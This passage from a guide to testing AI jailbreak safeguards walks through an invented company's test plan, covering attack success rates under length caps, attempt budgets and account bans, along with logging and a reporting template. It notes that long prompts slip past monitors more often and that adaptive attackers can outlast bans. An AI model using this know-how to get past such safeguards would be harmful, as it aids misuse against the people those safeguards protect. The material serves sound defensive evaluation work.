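| System | Model name and exact version, access route, plan, region and host | Check whether two runs tested the same product |
| Time | Start and end of the run, and the time of each call | Match a change in results to an announced update |
| Generation settings | System prompt, randomness settings, seed, context length and answer length | Repeat the run, or find out why it differs |
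| Requests and attacks | Full text, version, hash, and token count of each prompt | Repeat the attack and detect shortened prompts |
| Attempts | Every response in order, including refusals, blocks and failed calls | Recalculate the ASR at any smaller budget |
| Judging | Judge version, instructions, randomness, verdicts and human checks | Score the old responses with a new judge |
| Account | Age, earlier use, warnings, flags shown and any suspension | See whether the account's history affected the result |
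| Simulated limits | Length cap, attempt budget, flag rule and how the tester chose them | Rerun the test with different limits |
| Exceptions | Lost models, excluded attacks, interrupted runs and reasons | Judge whether the missing data biased the result |

Small omissions can make a run hard to reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues published their models' settings in detail but warned that they had not fully specified how the test chose among several responses.

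Testers should save the full responses because providers rarely give access to earlier versions of a product. If a better judge becomes available in June, rescoring the saved responses is usually the only way to correct a figure from March. Testers should store the responses securely, since successful jailbreaks produce harmful text.

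## A worked test plan

Tern is an invented company, and all the numbers in this example are invented too. It sells access to one language model through a consumer chat app and a developer interface. Tern wants to know how often an attacker could get harmful help from each product under the limits customers face. Before testing, it decides that a product passes only if its attack success rate (ASR) is below 20% even after adding the margin of error.

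The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also recommends starting by stating what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The developer then lists the safeguards, collects evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

### A threat model for each product

NIST, the US standards agency, explains in a draft guideline that misuse risk depends on the model, on attackers' resources and constraints, and on how companies build the model into applications. Tern therefore needs a separate threat model for each of its two products, even though both run the same model.

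| | Chat app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No expertise in the harmful subject; copies published jailbreaks | The same, but can write a script |
| Money | None | $500 |
| Accounts | A new one for each harmful request | A new one for each harmful request |
| Longest input | 30,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Usage limit | 100 messages a day | Price: $1 per million tokens |
| After a block | A fixed message | An error code |
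| Enforcement | Account closes at the fifth flag | Account closes at the fifth flag |

These attackers have less money than the "novice" in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), who has little relevant experience and up to $30,000. Tern's threat models allow 200 accounts, more than most people would open, so an ASR of 10% means 20 answers.

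The developer will probably lose the account long before running out of money. A 200,000-token prompt costs 20 cents, so $500 pays for 2,500 of them, but the account closes at its fifth flag.

### Requests and settings

Tern chooses 200 requests that its usage policy forbids, 40 in each of five categories: fraud, malware, weapons, harassment and stalking. Equal numbers keep one large category from dominating the average. But with only 40 requests, each category's result has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points when the rate is near 50%.

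What counts as success depends on the category. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message can do harm just by existing, while instructions for a harmful activity may need to be correct and usable. For instructions, Tern borrows a scale from Clymer and colleagues, where 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as the model's answer without safeguards. Tern counts 0.5 or more as a success and saves the score, so a reader who prefers a threshold of 0.8 can recalculate.

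Each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, a question about how to write a threatening letter might be paired with one about how to respond to such a letter. The partners are there to measure how often a defense rejects harmless requests, which can differ even between defenses that block attacks about equally well. Luo and Han tested combinations of filters on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Two of the combinations cut attack success by 90% and 92% on average, but the first rejected 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts and the second rejected 8.0%.

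The test has three kinds of limit:

- **Length:** 4,000 tokens, which most testers can reproduce; 30,000, the chat app's limit; and 200,000, the developer interface's limit.
- **Attempts per request:** 1, 5, 20 or 100.
- **Bans:** at the first flag, at the fifth flag, or never.

Four attempt budgets, three ban rules and three length caps give 36 combinations. The four budgets add up to 126 attempts, so Tern would need up to 226,800 target calls to test each combination separately on 200 requests (126 × 3 × 3 × 200).

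### One log for all the limits

Tern can get the same 36 results from 60,000 calls. It makes 100 attempts on each request at each length cap and closes no accounts. For each attempt, it records whether the monitor flagged it and whether the answer was a success. It then calculates how each limit would have changed the results.

For each request, let F be the number of the attempt that first succeeded and T the number of the attempt that raised the last flag allowed. With an attempt budget of B, the attacker succeeds if

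F ≤ the smaller of B and T

Suppose that, on one request, the monitor flags attempts 4, 9, 15, 22 and 31, and attempt 26 is the first success. An attacker limited to 20 attempts fails. An attacker limited to 100 attempts succeeds if the account closes at the fifth flag (attempt 31), but fails if it closes at the first (attempt 4).

As in the ban model, a flagged answer counts as a success. If the product withholds flagged answers, F should be the first unflagged success. If accounts stay open for another 50 attempts after the last flag, the tester adds 50 to T. An attack that sends ten prompts at once gets all ten replies before the account closes, so T moves to the end of that batch.

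Tern can apply every limit except the length cap after a run. An attacker with room for 200,000 tokens writes different prompts from one with room for 4,000, so each length cap needs its own run.

In Tern's results, stopping each request at its first success would reduce the 60,000 calls to about 44,000. Tern continues past the first success to guard against the judge's false successes and to allow estimates for more than 100 attempts. A person reads the earliest accepted answer for each request and, if it is useless, reads the next accepted answer. This takes at least 220 readings across the three runs.

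Long prompts also add to the expense. If every prompt filled its cap, the three runs would process about 4.7 billion input tokens, 85% of them in the 200,000-token run. Tern could run the test at that cap for 20 attempts first and stop there if the product already fails.

The complete plan needs more than the main log:

| Part of the test | Target calls |
|---|---|
| Attack: 200 requests × 3 caps × 100 attempts | 60,000 |
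| Unmodified requests, 100 attempts each | 20,000 |
| Harmless partners, once alone and once inside the attack at each cap | 800 |
| Repeat of 40 requests on another day, at the chat cap | 4,000 |
| Attack that adapts, with bans enforced, on the chat app | About 5,000 |

The unmodified requests need only one run because they are short enough to fit under every cap. Tern repeats 40 requests on another day to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

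### Attacks that react to the limits

Results computed from the log are correct only if the attacker would have sent the same prompts under the simulated limit. This holds for attacks that work through a fixed list or vary a request at random. It can also hold for attacks that reword after each refusal, as long as they ignore their remaining budget and any warnings.

If an attack plans around its budget, cutting the log of a longer run does not necessarily show what the attack would do with fewer calls. One attack that He and colleagues tested starts with four warm-up rounds, which use up target calls. If a tester cuts its log at five calls, much of what remains is warm-up. An attacker who knew the limit was five calls could skip those rounds. The five-call result is correct for the version tested, but it may understate what the method could do.

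Bans cause the same problem, because people who get a warning may change what they send. Since an attacker can always ignore the warning, a good attacker who reacts should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Cutting a log therefore tends to make bans look more effective than they are.

The company's system also has to ignore the attacker's history. Luo and Han left the most advanced commercial models out of their study partly because a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations. If that happened during a logged run, the hundredth attempt would face stricter filters than the first, and the results without bans would be too low. Tern can turn off these stricter filters for its own test accounts, but an outside tester usually can't.

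For attacks that react, Tern has to run the test again with the limits in force. Clymer and colleagues suggest doing this without closing testers' accounts, because closing them would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. Instead, testers learn when the company would have banned them, and each of these bans adds to the time on their record, so they have a reason to avoid flags. A second team measures how long it takes to get a replacement account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team couldn't try.

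Tern needs a simpler version because it is measuring the success rate under one rule. An attacker model reads each reply and each warning, and the run ends at the fifth flag. If the monitor flags one attempt in five, each account lasts about 25 attempts, so 200 requests take about 5,000 calls instead of 20,000.

### Reading the results

These are the invented results for the attack that ignores the limits. Each half point represents one request.

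| Length cap | Account closes | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | At first flag | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| | At fifth flag | 0.5% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| | Never | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| 30,000 tokens | At first flag | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| | At fifth flag | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| | Never | 1.0% | 3.5% | 11.5% | 26.5% |
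| 200,000 tokens | At first flag | 3.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| | At fifth flag | 3.5% | 15.0% | 38.0% | 59.0% |
| | Never | 3.5% | 15.0% | 38.0% | 60.5% |

With 200 requests, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way when the ASR is 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.069

The margin of error shrinks to about 4.6 points at 12.5%, the chat app's result under its own limits. The true rate is probably between 8% and 17%, so the chat app passes against this attack. The developer interface, at 59%, clearly fails.

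Comparisons between ban rules are more precise than comparisons between separate tests. The results for every rule come from the same log, so any request that succeeds under a strict rule also succeeds under a lenient one. At the chat cap, 28 requests succeed only when the account never closes, a difference of 14 points with a margin of error of about 5. Two independent sets of 200 requests would have given a margin of nearly 8.

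The limits interact because an attack ends when the attacker uses up the attempt budget or is banned, whichever comes first. On average, the fifth flag comes after 5 ÷ q attempts, where q is the share of attempts that the monitor flags. In Tern's log, q is 25% at 4,000 tokens, 20% at 30,000 and 4% at 200,000, which puts the fifth flag at about attempt 20, 25 and 125 respectively. At 30,000 tokens, the ban has a large effect because it ends most attacks before they reach 100 attempts. At 200,000, it has little effect because most attackers use up their 100 attempts first.

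A higher length cap therefore helps the attacker in two ways, because longer prompts succeed more often and the monitor misses more of them, as Chen and colleagues found with real classifiers. A tester who applied the flag rate from short prompts to long ones would greatly overestimate how well the five-flag rule protects the developer interface.

A wrong guess about a limit matters for some products and not for others:

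| Wrong guess | Reported ASR | Actual ASR | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer interface accepts 30,000 tokens, not 200,000 | 12.5% | 59.0% | Passes a product that fails |
| The chat app accepts 200,000 tokens, not 30,000 | 59.0% | 12.5% | Fails a product that passes |
| The chat app accepts 4,000 tokens, not 30,000 | 9.0% | 12.5% | None |
| Chat attackers get 20 attempts, not 100 | 10.5% | 12.5% | None while bans work |
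| The chat app closes accounts, when it never does | 12.5% | 26.5% | Passes a product that fails |
| The developer interface closes accounts, when it never does | 59.0% | 60.5% | None |

The guess about attempts would matter a lot if the chat app didn't ban anyone. The ASR would then be 11.5% at 20 attempts and 26.5% at 100. Even 26.5% would underestimate a patient attacker's success, because the app's allowance renews every day.

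Banning accounts at the first flag would still leave the developer interface with an ASR of 34%, and customers wouldn't tolerate it. When Tern runs its monitor over 20,000 ordinary chat messages, it gets 20 false flags, a rate of 0.1%. In the earlier example, a one-flag rule with that false-flag rate wrongly hit most ordinary accounts every month.

The flag rate is the least certain number in the test, because it depends on the attack. If Tern's attack had raised a flag on 5% of attempts at the chat cap instead of 20%, the five-flag rule would have allowed an ASR of about 24%, and the app would have failed. Flag rates can realistically vary this much. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, He and colleagues found that the interface blocked 15%, 29% and 40% of the calls from three versions of one attack. The version with the fewest blocks was the most successful. If each block had counted as a flag, the three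 tests of 100 requests would each have raised between about 180 and 640 flags.

With bans enforced, Tern's adaptive attack succeeds on 18.5% of requests, and the margin of error extends to about 24%, above the 20% line. Part of the gap between 12.5% and 18.5% comes from using a different kind of attack, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of adapting to bans. But the threat model doesn't stop an attacker from using the stronger attack, so Tern should not pass the chat app.

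The 20% line itself has no connection to how much harm would follow. Clymer and colleagues propose one by converting safeguards into time. Suppose an attacker without safeguards in the way could use Q answers a day, and that getting around the safeguards for r answers takes E(r) extra days. Then

chance of causing harm after r ÷ Q + E(r) days, with safeguards = chance after r ÷ Q days, without them

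An attacker who needs 40 answers and can use four a day would need ten days without safeguards. At an ASR of 12.5%, they get roughly one answer from Tern's chat app for every eight accounts. If a replacement account takes two hours to set up, each answer takes 16 hours, and 40 answers take 80 working days of eight hours. This adds 80 days to the original ten, so the attacker is as likely to succeed after 90 days as they would have been after ten without safeguards.

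Experts then estimate how many people would start such a project, how many would persist for 90 days, and how much damage a success would do. Tern could choose the highest ASR that keeps the expected harm acceptable. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It suits only harms that take many requests. The conversion from ASR to time is also rough, because some of Tern's requests are much harder than others and would take far more than eight accounts.

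### A one-page reporting template

The AI Security Institute publishes a template of questions about a company's safeguards as a whole. The template below covers a single jailbreak test of one product, using Tern's chat app as the example. The log and the full list of records go in a separate file.

| Field | Tern's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The app must not give people without expertise useful help with five prohibited uses |
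| Attacker | No expertise or money; copies published jailbreaks; one new account per request |
| Product and dates | Chat app, free plan, model version 4.2, 1–12 March |
| Safeguards running | Trained refusals, input and output classifiers |
| Safeguards simulated | Account bans |
| Requests | 200 harmful, 40 in each of five categories; 200 matched harmless |
| Success | Score of at least 0.5 for instructions; a usable message for harassment |
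| Limits | 30,000 tokens, 100 attempts, account closes at fifth flag |
| Source of each limit | Measured input cap, published allowance, internal ban rule |
| Flag rate | 20% of attack attempts; 0.1% of ordinary messages |
| Main result | 12.5% (25 of 200), margin 4.6 points |
| Same attack without bans | 26.5% |
| Fixed comparison: 4,000 tokens, 20 attempts, no bans | 9.5% |
| Unmodified requests, 100 attempts, no bans | 6.0% |
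| Attack that adapts, bans enforced | 18.5% (37 of 200), margin 5.4 points |
| Harmless requests refused or flagged | 6 of 200 |
| Judging | Automatic judge; a person confirmed each counted success and read 200 rejected answers |
| Not tested | Images, long conversations, more than 100 attempts |
| Verdict against the 20% line | Not passed |
| Log | File hash, and who can inspect it |
| Next test due | 12 April, or sooner after a product change |

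Readers can see from the entry for the source of each limit which numbers Tern measured and which it assumed. An outside tester who doesn't know the ban rule would write "unknown" there and report the results for all three rules. Readers can use the fixed comparison to set Tern's result beside another company's if both used the same requests, attack and judge.

### Revising the limits

Tern checks every limit once a month and after each announced change to the product. If a change affects only when an attacker has to stop, Tern can recalculate the results from the log. If it affects what attackers can send or what the model answers, Tern has to make new calls.

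| Change to the product | What Tern does |
|---|---|
| New message allowance or flag limit, within the 100 logged attempts | Recalculates from the log |
| Tougher checks on new accounts | Revises the number of accounts in the threat model and recalculates |
| Retrained monitor that flags messages but doesn't block them | Runs the saved prompts and answers through the new monitor, then recalculates |
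| Retrained classifier that blocks prompts | Counts newly blocked attempts as failures, and makes new calls for prompts that it no longer blocks |
| Higher length cap, or a new way to upload text | Runs the attack at the new cap |
| New model version or system prompt | Repeats the whole test |
| New published jailbreak | Tests it under the product's current limits |

Everything above assumes an attack that ignores the limits. After any change to the ban rule or the monitor, Tern also reruns the adaptive attack, because the earlier run shows only how the attack behaved under the old rule or monitor.

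Tern reports the result under the new limits and keeps the fixed comparison at 4,000 tokens, 20 attempts and no bans. If the main result fell from 12.5% to 9% after Tern lowered the flag limit, but the fixed comparison stayed at 9.5%, readers could see that the model hadn't become harder to jailbreak.

The last row of the table applies even when Tern has changed nothing. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets, and that the company get one month to respond when the estimated risk is heading above its threshold. In their example simulation, the risk took about three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was fast enough. They chose that deadline arbitrarily, and it would be too long for a harm that someone could cause within a few days of getting the answers.
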